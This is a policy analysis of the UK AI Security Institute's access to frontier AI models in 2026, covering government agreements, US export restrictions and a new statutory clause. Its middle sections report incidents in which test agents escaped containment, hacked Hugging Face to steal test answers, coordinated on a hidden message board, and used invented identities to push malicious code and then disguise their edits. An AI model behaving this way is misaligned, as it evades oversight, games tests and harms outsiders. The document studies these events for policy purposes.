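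The third agreement is the only one that covers access to models. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December and lasting 36 months, the company promises to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". This wording is almost the same as the "priority access" of 2023, so although the agreement looks like progress after the row over Gemini 2.5 Pro, it leaves the same gap. Google could show the institute its next model a day after launch without contradicting the agreement.

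Google DeepMind and the institute also signed a separate research agreement that day. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote for the company that it would share proprietary models, data and ideas. The joint work would cover ways of monitoring a model's reasoning and AI's effects on users' wellbeing and the economy. In connection with tests of models including Gemini 3, they named the same three private testers that Google had named in August. They gave none of the test dates that the signatories had asked for.

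The institute is a small part of all three memoranda. Anthropic's also covers AI in public services, OpenAI's covers data centres and other infrastructure, and Google's covers a possible "Gemini for Government" and early use of its scientific tools by British researchers. The government mostly agrees to collaborate and explore, and Google's memorandum rules out any financial commitment. These wider interests could improve or worsen the institute's access to models. A company that hopes to sell to the government has a reason to cooperate with the institute, but if the government hopes for investment from that company, it has a reason not to complain when a model arrives late.

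More detailed terms may exist in private. DSIT wrote in its 2026 annual report that the institute had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers", but did not name the developers or describe the terms. These may be the contracts that Matt Clifford told MPs about in November 2023. All three memoranda allow for separate binding agreements, so some of the private terms could be enforceable. Even if they are, a company would have to provide only what it had agreed to, and Parliament could not check whether it had done so.

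### How a refusal stays out of sight

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before sharing it with the institute, and the public did not learn this for five months. Google disclosed it under pressure from campaigners and journalists, after ministers had passed up a chance to tell Parliament in July. If ministers stay silent about late or missing models even when asked, the absence of other known cases is very weak evidence that there were none.

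The published successes are also a biased sample, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose which findings to describe and both had good results to report. Their accounts are strong evidence that voluntary access can work, but readers can infer little from them about how often it does.

At its best, voluntary cooperation has worked very well. The 2025 collaborations relied on company engineers who built special versions of their systems, explained how the defences worked and met the testers every week. A law could require a company to hand over a model and documents, but could not easily make its staff that helpful.

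The weakness is that the company also chooses which models to share and when. Clifford warned in 2023 that competition would shorten testing, and Google's hurry to release Gemini 2.5 Pro is the sort of case he warned about. Companies may be least willing to wait for the institute when a rival is close behind, and those launches most need an outside check.

Narayan was more confident. In February he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute's access before deployment was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to change the institute's design (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2026). His comparison is with countries that get almost no access, so it doesn't show that Britain's is sufficient. By July he called the institute's ability to get models "very tenuous", but he still argued that it came from the institute's expertise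 and that changing the system might put it at risk.

The government could settle much of this without a law by publishing when the institute received each model and when the model was released. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for a similar list in May 2024.

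## Summer 2026: agents leave their test environments and compulsory testing returns to the agenda

A published list of dates would show whether the institute had seen each model before its release. The list would omit the model that did most to revive the argument for a law in July 2026, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing internally how well they could hack, with the usual filters off to measure their full ability. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's network, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

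GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from an internal research prototype. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the prototype, and restricted access to it after the incident.

The trouble started during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, which became an improvised message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. One team at OpenAI noticed such behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. They closed the holes they knew of and the tests resumed. The agents were back online by 8 July and running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company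 called the episode a "warning shot".

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic said that some Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Sandle reported for Reuters. A week later Meta disclosed that Irregular, a security firm testing a Meta model, had mistakenly let the model onto the internet, where it exploited a flaw in an outside service. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) discussed these cases alongside one from the British government's testers.

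### The institute's own incident

Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran seven models through an old cyber range and a new one, 122 times in all, to compare the two ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. It attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

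In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that agents had come close to succeeding in several cases and that stopping them had depended on human vigilance.

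Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine, about one in five of its 43 runs. That rate is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. AISI also could not tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

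The institute had given these agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Some of the task instructions were faulty and led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. Faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. But OpenAI found a similar pattern, in that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their message board were ones that none of its models had ever solved.

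The institute's staff found out on 28 July, when a general security alarm detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within an hour. AISI had no system monitoring the evaluation as it ran. It wrote that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Its staff must now justify internet access each time, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

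### Danger before release

AISI concluded that harm can arise when capable agents take unintended action in "an internal research or privileged-access setting", as well as when people misuse public models. The British debate had mostly been about testing models before release, as in the Bletchley statement, Labour's unpublished bill and ministers' answers to Parliament. A test just before release would have missed both OpenAI's prototype, which had no release date, and Mythos 5, which was not on sale in the form AISI was using.

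Testing earlier could help, since an outside tester with access to OpenAI's prototype in late May might have noticed that it kept looking for ways out. But it would also mean running more tests on models whose behaviour their makers understand least, and in both cases the agents attacked real outsiders during a test. Testers learn most about a model's abilities when its safeguards are off and it has tools, time and a hard problem, which is also when it can do most damage.

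A legal duty would also have to define what the testers test. eWeek pointed out that the duty could cover only the underlying model, or an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection. The second definition is closer to what went wrong in July, but it is harder to write into law because a developer can connect the same model to different tools every week.

### A new prime minister and no technology department

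The response fell to a new government under Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that week after Keir Starmer resigned. On 20 July he made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister at cabinet level, according to Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). OpenAI made its disclosure the next day, and on 22 July Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that had housed the institute since it was founded.

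Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department shakeup* quotes a Labour source who had told the Financial Times that the department "needs to be mainstreamed" and had not been performing as well as it should. The technology industry mostly disliked the idea. Science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, digital policy to the culture department, and AI to the centre of government.

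It is a little unclear where in the centre of government the institute now sits. The Cabinet Office fact sheet of 22 July assigned it to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* mentioned the institute in one sentence, which assigned it to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new body that combines No. 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. Narayan leads the AI Taskforce there. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. Its stated remit is to transform public services and unlock growth.

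Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, thought the break-up was a mistake, objecting in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the AI minister now had responsibilities in two departments instead of the support of a single department. The July incidents involved both AI and cyber security. According to SC Media UK, a government affairs lawyer at the software company Elastic worried that cyber security policy had gone to a department with other priorities while the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still in Parliament. She asked whether it could stay coordinated with AI policy.

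In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko said that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". Computer Weekly reported that the minister, Ruth Anderson, pointed to Narayan's new role in reply. The disruption he feared does not seem to have affected testing, since the institute evaluated OpenAI's next two leading models that autumn. The effect on policy is harder to judge. Narayan gained a seat at Cabinet and the institute moved closer to the prime minister, but officials were changing departments just as MPs began asking what the incidents meant for the law.

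### Narayan leaves the door open

Narayan had set out his position at the Business and Trade Committee hearing on 8 July, before any of the incidents became public. OpenAI's agents happened to get back online the same day. He told MPs that legislation was "secondary to the outcome", which was to make Britain about the best place in the world for checking models before deployment. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had gained pre-deployment access through statute, but he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing at some point.

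Charlie Maynard put it to Narayan that Britain could not stop a model's release. Narayan agreed and added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models from spreading either, so it had to become more resilient instead of trying to contain the technology. This is a fair point about open-weight models, but it applies less to what happened at OpenAI, where one company held the model and failed to contain it.

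In a Reuters interview published on 3 August, after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, Narayan said that if circumstances changed and regulation seemed likely to help protect the public, "of course, we will look at it". He did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". Sandle took this to mean that Britain would consider regulating if voluntary testing was no longer enough. ITPro's *Reports* ran the remarks under a headline about possible regulation amid concern over "rogue AI", but Narayan's position had changed very little since July, when he had not ruled out a law either.

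He also did not say what would count as insufficient. In 2023 Viscount Camrose had told peers that a company's refusal to cooperate would be evidence for regulating quickly. No company had refused this time. OpenAI and Anthropic, the institute's closest partners, had both disclosed their own incidents. As evidence that the system worked, Narayan cited the institute's pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. That measure covers only models intended for release, so even complete access to them would not show whether the institute could test prototypes that companies kept for internal use.

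Ministers had long argued that existing regulators could handle most AI problems. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told Reuters that it was aware of the hacking incidents and was monitoring developments closely. But its powers concern personal data, which an agent may not access when it steals the answers to a test.

### The September letters

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), put four sets of questions about AI safety to him:

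- What did the government think the Hugging Face incident implied for Britain's AI safety framework?
- What reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and were they adequate?
- What had the government discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing controls, and how confident was it that their testing before deployment was robust enough?
- Were voluntary commitments still sufficient, or was the government considering statutory requirements?

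She asked for a reply by 18 September. On 7 September, Narayan gave Parliament a written statement on the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute. He said that people had set the tasks but the agents alone had decided how to carry them out, working for hours or days with little or no further human involvement.

Onwurah received a reply on 18 September from the science minister, Chris McDonald. McDonald (2026) addressed only the other subject of her letter and wrote that Narayan would respond separately on AI safety. There is no known public reply from Narayan to the four sets of questions.

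The other subject was Matt Clifford, who had led the summit negotiations in 2023 and described the access contracts to MPs. He was joining Anthropic, in what Onwurah called a "global lobbying role", while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He resigned from the agency two days after her letter, and McDonald let him stay until November on condition that he kept out of decisions that might favour Anthropic. None of this suggests that he affected the institute's access, but it does show that a system based on goodwill depends on a small number of people, who can leave to work for the AI companies.

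Another committee, the business committee, was struggling to arrange a meeting with the institute as it finished an inquiry into AI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, its chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that his MPs had requested a meeting in July and the institute had not confirmed it until September. The institute had then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. The reorganisation and the incident may explain the delay, but no statute obliges the institute to report to Parliament, so MPs too had to rely on its cooperation.

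Later that month the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced an evidence session for October. Its list of possible questions included whether testing before release should be "legally mandatory" and whether companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents. In a letter to Byrne the next day, Narayan (2026) wrote that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He sounded less open at Labour's conference. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan, when asked there about superintelligence, argued that British copyright law and a lack of data centres already prevented anyone from building it in the country, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

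### Would an access power have prevented either incident?

A legal power to compel testing would not have prevented the institute's incident. Anthropic and OpenAI had already supplied the models with the cyber filters off, and such a power could hardly have obtained more. The institute had also tested Mythos 5 before July, though in what Maynard called a compressed window, and the extent and severity of the behaviour still surprised it. Better containment would have helped, and ministers can order that without an Act because the institute is part of a government department. If Parliament did grant an access power, the institute would hold more unreleased models with their safeguards off and would need stricter containment than it had in July.

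In the Hugging Face case, a power to test models before release would not have applied to a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Parliament could extend the power to models still in development, but the institute would first have to know that they existed. Even then, it is unclear what a hacking test would have added, because OpenAI already knew that its models were good at hacking. Its statement of 21 July cited the institute's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The people in charge did not know that agents had been escaping their restrictions for weeks, although a team inside the company had seen signs of this in May.

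A duty to report incidents is meant to address that gap. An agent first got online on 26 May, 46 days before the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. A report in those weeks could have led senior staff and outside experts to look at the problem sooner. But nobody had come to harm by then, so a rule that covered only serious damage would not have required a report. The rule would need to cover near misses, and even then a company can report only what its staff recognise as important.

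An American bill shows how easily the drafting can go wrong. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, their bill would require reports only of a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only when these occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a structured test, so the bill would have exempted the Hugging Face breach, as well as the institute's own incident. The draft predated OpenAI's disclosure by eight days.

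Reports are also more useful if someone can check them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally through independent researchers. OpenAI brought in the outside groups METR and Redwood Research, which published their own report. But OpenAI did not give the logs from the breach to two members of Congress who had written to it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). A legal power to demand records would be more helpful here than a power to demand models.

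Containment rules address the direct cause, but a rule that simply required isolation would have failed. OpenAI would have complied on paper, because it had already cut its models off from the internet, and they got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. The rule most likely to have prevented the break-in is a duty to stop testing after a breach until the company understands what happened. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, and the agents were online again three days later.

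Britain would find such a rule hard to enforce, because British law has even less power over a training run on American computers than over a release to British customers. Parliament could make incident reports a condition of doing business in Britain, but inspecting containment inside a Californian laboratory would probably require the company's consent or the US government's help. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed access to models, containment during training and internal use, and incident reporting as three separate gaps in British law. The summer's events support treating them separately, because legal powers in each area would have had different effects, and access to models would have helped least.

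Access to models still helps against this kind of danger. The institute later tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack simulated outsiders. This depended on an unreleased version without cyber filters, which OpenAI provided voluntarily. If a developer refused to provide such a version, the institute could not run such a test before release, and perhaps not afterwards either.

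## September and October 2026: the White House asks companies to hold models back from British testers

In September 2026 Anthropic withheld a model with reduced safeguards from the institute, apparently at the US government's request. The White House had been taking more control over who could use the newest American models since June.

### The summer's restrictions

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

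The evidence for this order is strong. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the order and a US official confirmed the letter. Reuters obtained a copy of the letter. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) reports that in it the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

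The legal basis is less certain, because the government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to firms selling chip technology to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

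Ingham (2026) reported on 15 June, in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, that Downing Street had lobbied for a British exemption. Downing Street did not get one, and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* repeated the Telegraph's quote from an unnamed source who saw "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. The department lifted the controls for every country on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Ticong reported that Anthropic let the institute test Mythos 5 during a US review of the model, so the institute may have fared better than British customers.

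In late June, the White House requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, an unnamed source told CNN's Gold in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to a leaked memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

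The extent of this control is disputed. In July two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could have the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the government had to approve the partners in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for sharing their most capable cyber models. A White House official, also unnamed, denied this and said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company may be legally free to refuse a request but think refusing unwise, having just seen a competitor lose its two best models for nearly three weeks.

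### The Commons committee's warning

On 7 July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science Diplomacy: Sovereignty, Strategy, and the Global Race*. The MPs cited the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for technology important to its economy and security, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said that without a realistic plan for sovereign capabilities in critical areas, Britain could see its access "cut off at the whim of its partners".

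The committee wanted the government to decide which technologies Britain had to own, which it could develop with others, and where it could safely rely on a partner. It found that ministers had "no coherent strategic framework" for using scientific partnerships in this way.

The MPs worried mainly that British users would lose models they depended on. A business could switch to another model, and the government was spending £500 million on British AI companies that might one day supply one. The institute cannot switch, because testing a British model would not show what an American one can do. It also needs models earlier than customers do, and often with safeguards removed, so it depends on American permission even more than businesses do. Later that month the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) wrote that it was unclear "whether and on what terms" Britain would have access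 to the most advanced AI.

### An unpublished American framework

In early June, President Trump had signed an executive order on the security risks of new models. It promised a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the US government 30 days before a wider release, and it ruled out turning this into a "licensing regime". At the end of June, OpenAI's executives said the process did not exist yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported their comments and added that, in the meantime, working with the government on a launch did not seem "all that voluntary".

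Officials met the companies on 4 August to finalise the process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* based its account of the meeting on people who spoke anonymously because the discussions were private. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

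Its existence is therefore well established, but most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed sources. They could not look up how long a review lasts or what a developer risks by skipping one. The British government also could not cite any public text on whether a friendly country may test a model during the American review.

### The request

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public. It also released Mythos 5.1, a version of the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, to approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations, TechSpot reported. A week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing, although similar American organisations had received it (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

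*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) noted that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic's own announcement partly confirms the story. It described the model as available only to "a set of US organisations" and said that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not say whether the institute had received the model. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

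Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy within the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official said the US was going first "because they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

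Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) noted that Politico had two sources, the official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. None of these three people, who include at least one from each government, spoke under their own name. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to questions. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged on the record that it lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but no one has confirmed on the record the American request that seems to have caused this.

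It is also unclear which other models the request affected. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover these launches and counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Neither company confirmed this. The evidence clearly shows a company withholding only one model, Mythos 5.1, and there is no firm evidence that OpenAI withheld any.

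The Americans had asked only to review models first, so British testers could still have had time with a model before its launch if the American review was quick. But the official's stated aim was to secure American systems, and fixing systems can take much longer than testing a model. Mythos 5.1 had been in use in the United States for more than three weeks when Politico published its story, and the institute apparently still did not have it. During that time American organisations could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, while the British government had to prepare for a hacking tool that its experts had not examined.

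There was a reasonable case for caution, since every extra holder of such a model adds some risk of theft or accident, and the institute's own agents had attacked real people and organisations in July. But the official cited the companies' nationality, an objection that would apply however careful the institute became. That objection has some basis in the 2023 Bletchley Park statement, which made each government mainly responsible for outside testing of its own country's models.

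### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to a Reuters summary published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the institute early access without falling foul of the White House. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

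*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan and said the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico had not named Google DeepMind among the companies that received the request. Either the request went to more companies than Politico knew, or the Telegraph was describing the institute's access in general.

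Butcher also wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, but "asked", the word Politico and Reuters used, is safer. In June the Commerce Department sent a letter under its legal powers over exports. No comparable document is known for September, and the office behind the request does not issue export controls.

Neither account of the reversal mentions any conditions, but there may have been some. The White House could have restored the institute's access and still insisted on seeing each model first. Anthropic had accepted security commitments in June to get its models back.

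Later events suggest that the reversal was real, at least for OpenAI, which let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra in November before its release. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. On 23 October the company published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report on the July incident. Anthropic and the institute were evidently still cooperating, but on the behaviour of Mythos 5, a model the institute already had.

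### What Britain's access depended on

In July Narayan had told MPs that Britain's access came from the institute's expertise. The institute was no less expert in September, but it still lost access to a model. Its expertise gives developers a reason to want British testing, but they still risk displeasing their own government if they allow it.

Anthropic had particular reason to be careful, because a government order had taken its best models off the market less than three months before it withheld Mythos 5.1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement that followed as "a fragile truce". A company in that position may well treat a request as a warning, even if the framework is called voluntary.

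Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 is the clearest refusal on record since the institute began testing models. Viscount Camrose had called such refusals evidence for regulating quickly, but a law aimed only at developers would have addressed only part of the cause.

Diplomacy worked fairly fast. The reversal became public 17 days after the request did, whereas an ordinary bill would have taken months. Ministers later argued that a legal duty could cause Britain to lose its access, but in September Britain lost some access without any such duty. The government has no published assurance that this will not happen again. The White House can repeat the request at any time, and Parliament may not find out unless journalists do.

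### If Britain had had an access power

Suppose a British law required developers to give the institute any frontier model at least 28 days before releasing it in Britain. Larkfield, the imaginary Californian developer, finishes its model 42 days before the planned launch, and the White House asks it to hold the model back from the institute for the first 30 of those days. If Larkfield agreed, the institute would have the model for 12 days before the launch, 16 fewer than the law requires.

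Larkfield could obey the Act and respect the American request by postponing the launch for 16 days. The delay would hurt it if a rival were close behind, but it would be lawful in both countries. Larkfield could also give the model to both governments at once, since only the Act would bind it, and truthfully tell Washington that it had no choice. Anthropic could not say that in September, because agreeing to the American request broke no British law. That difference is the best argument for an access power to come out of the episode.

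The argument has limits, because Larkfield would also consider the consequences of refusing the White House's request. A British fine would probably have a known maximum, whereas an American export order could cut off all its foreign customers overnight. If Larkfield feared such an order, it might choose to risk the fine.

Larkfield might also avoid the duty by not releasing the model in Britain. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty that depended on release in Britain would not have covered it. Fable 5.1, which shared the same underlying model, was on general release. To cover Mythos 5.1, Parliament would have had to extend the duty to every version of a model once any version was on sale in Britain. The institute would then have had a legal claim to a version that no British customer could buy, and the White House would probably have objected to that more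 strongly than to ordinary testing.

If the request became a legal order like the one in June, with no licence for the institute, postponing the launch would no longer help, because Larkfield would break American law whenever it gave the model to British testers. Inviting them to California would not help either, since the June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Larkfield's managers and computers are within easy reach of American prosecutors, so it would almost certainly obey the order and break the British Act.

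Parliament would have to decide in advance whether an American order excused a developer from the British duty. If it did, the US government could suspend the duty for any American model by sending a letter. Such letters are normally private, so the institute might be unable to tell whether an order was real unless the Act also required the developer to disclose it, which American law might forbid. If an American order were no excuse, Britain would be fining Larkfield for obeying its own government. The testers still would not get the model, and the company could respond by leaving the British market.

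A legal power to require access would therefore work best on a company that was merely reluctant, and might help one that wanted to resist an informal request from the White House. It would also make American interference harder, because the White House would need a legal basis and a responsible official to override a British statute, whereas in September an unpublished request was enough. If the US government formally ordered a company to withhold a model, the institute would need an exemption or a licence from that government. Britain's only reported attempt to get an exemption, in June, was for British access generally, and it failed.

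## October and November 2026: the first statutory powers, over AI agents in essential services

On 12 October 2026, a day after the Telegraph reported that Washington had relented, Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the same written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology, but he still did not propose a law requiring them to hand over their models. He said ministers were considering how to strengthen a cyber security bill, already in the House of Lords, against the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

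A week later the government tabled a new clause on AI agents, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October. The clause would give ministers their first statutory powers over agents that escape human control, but ministers could use them only after something had gone wrong.

### The bill before the clause

The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as electricity, hospitals and drinking water, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The bill extends these rules to data centres, managed service providers (firms that run other organisations' IT) and large load controllers, which a minister told the Lords manage significant flows of electricity to or from smart appliances (Westminster Brief transcript). It also lets regulators apply the rules to an essential service's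 most important suppliers, and changes the rules on incident reports, information and enforcement. Ministers could later extend the regime to other activities by regulation.

Members of both Houses had been trying to get AI into the bill since the winter. In February Ben Spencer, a Conservative frontbencher, moved an amendment that would have added to the factors to consider in reporting an incident whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way new to its sector, even if someone had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, regulators would otherwise file a new kind of AI failure as an ordinary incident, nobody would spot the pattern, and the same failure would happen again elsewhere. The evidence proposed sending these reports to the institute, which would look for patterns and help to warn other sectors.

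The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much stronger measure. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* describes his proposal to let ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an emergency. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service already included chatbots and large language models, according to UK Parliament's running list of amendments. Her amendment suggests that the position of AI developers under the bill was unclear.

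### What the clause allows

The powers apply when a compromise may be due to a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. The word "may" is sensible because, in the first hours after an incident, investigators often cannot tell whether an agent exceeded its instructions, an employee misused it or an outsider hijacked it. If they had to prove the cause before using their powers, they might never find it.

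A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital has not lost control of it, so the attack probably would not trigger the clause, though the hospital would have to report a serious attack under the ordinary rules. The clause also does not apply to a model that merely looks dangerous in a test.

The clause leaves the definitions to regulations, and these will be hard to write. Software has acted automatically for decades, so ministers will have to decide what makes a program an AI agent, as well as what counts as losing control. People could disagree about whether the institute's own incident in July was a loss of control or a badly designed test. It was more clearly a loss of oversight, because nothing was monitoring the agents as they ran.

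The regulations could also create some or all of the powers to inspect, to require tests and to penalise non-compliance. Ministers must first consult, and Parliament must approve the regulations, so the clause will place no new duties on companies on the day the bill becomes law. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. The programme in Narayan's statement was broader, as it also included near misses and reducing AI risk across organisations.

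Ministers have yet to settle the penalties for the AI powers. For the regime as a whole, the bill as introduced set a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A fine based on turnover would worry a large American AI developer far more than a fixed sum.

### Who is covered

The regime covers organisations whose failure would disrupt daily life, but leaves out most of the economy, including food companies. UK Parliament's page for the bill lists a July letter from Narayan to MPs explaining why food companies are excluded. If an agent escaped control at a supermarket chain and emptied its warehouses, the clause would probably not apply, even if serious shortages followed.

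Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that companies in the newly added sectors are in scope if they provide the relevant service in the UK, wherever they are established. An AI developer that also runs a cloud service may already have duties for that service, but these concern the security of its computers and do not require it to let anyone examine its models before release.

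### Could ministers regulate AI companies anywhere?

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) argued that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. On Smith's reading, ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect the companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. The government's factsheet on the measures says they are not a general framework for regulating AI.

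Smith is right that a foreign headquarters would not by itself put a developer out of scope. But the power depends on a connection with a British essential service and a suspected loss of oversight or control there, whereas a general power to regulate AI companies would apply to a company because it makes AI. A Californian developer with no customers in those services would have no duties under the clause, however dangerous its next model was.

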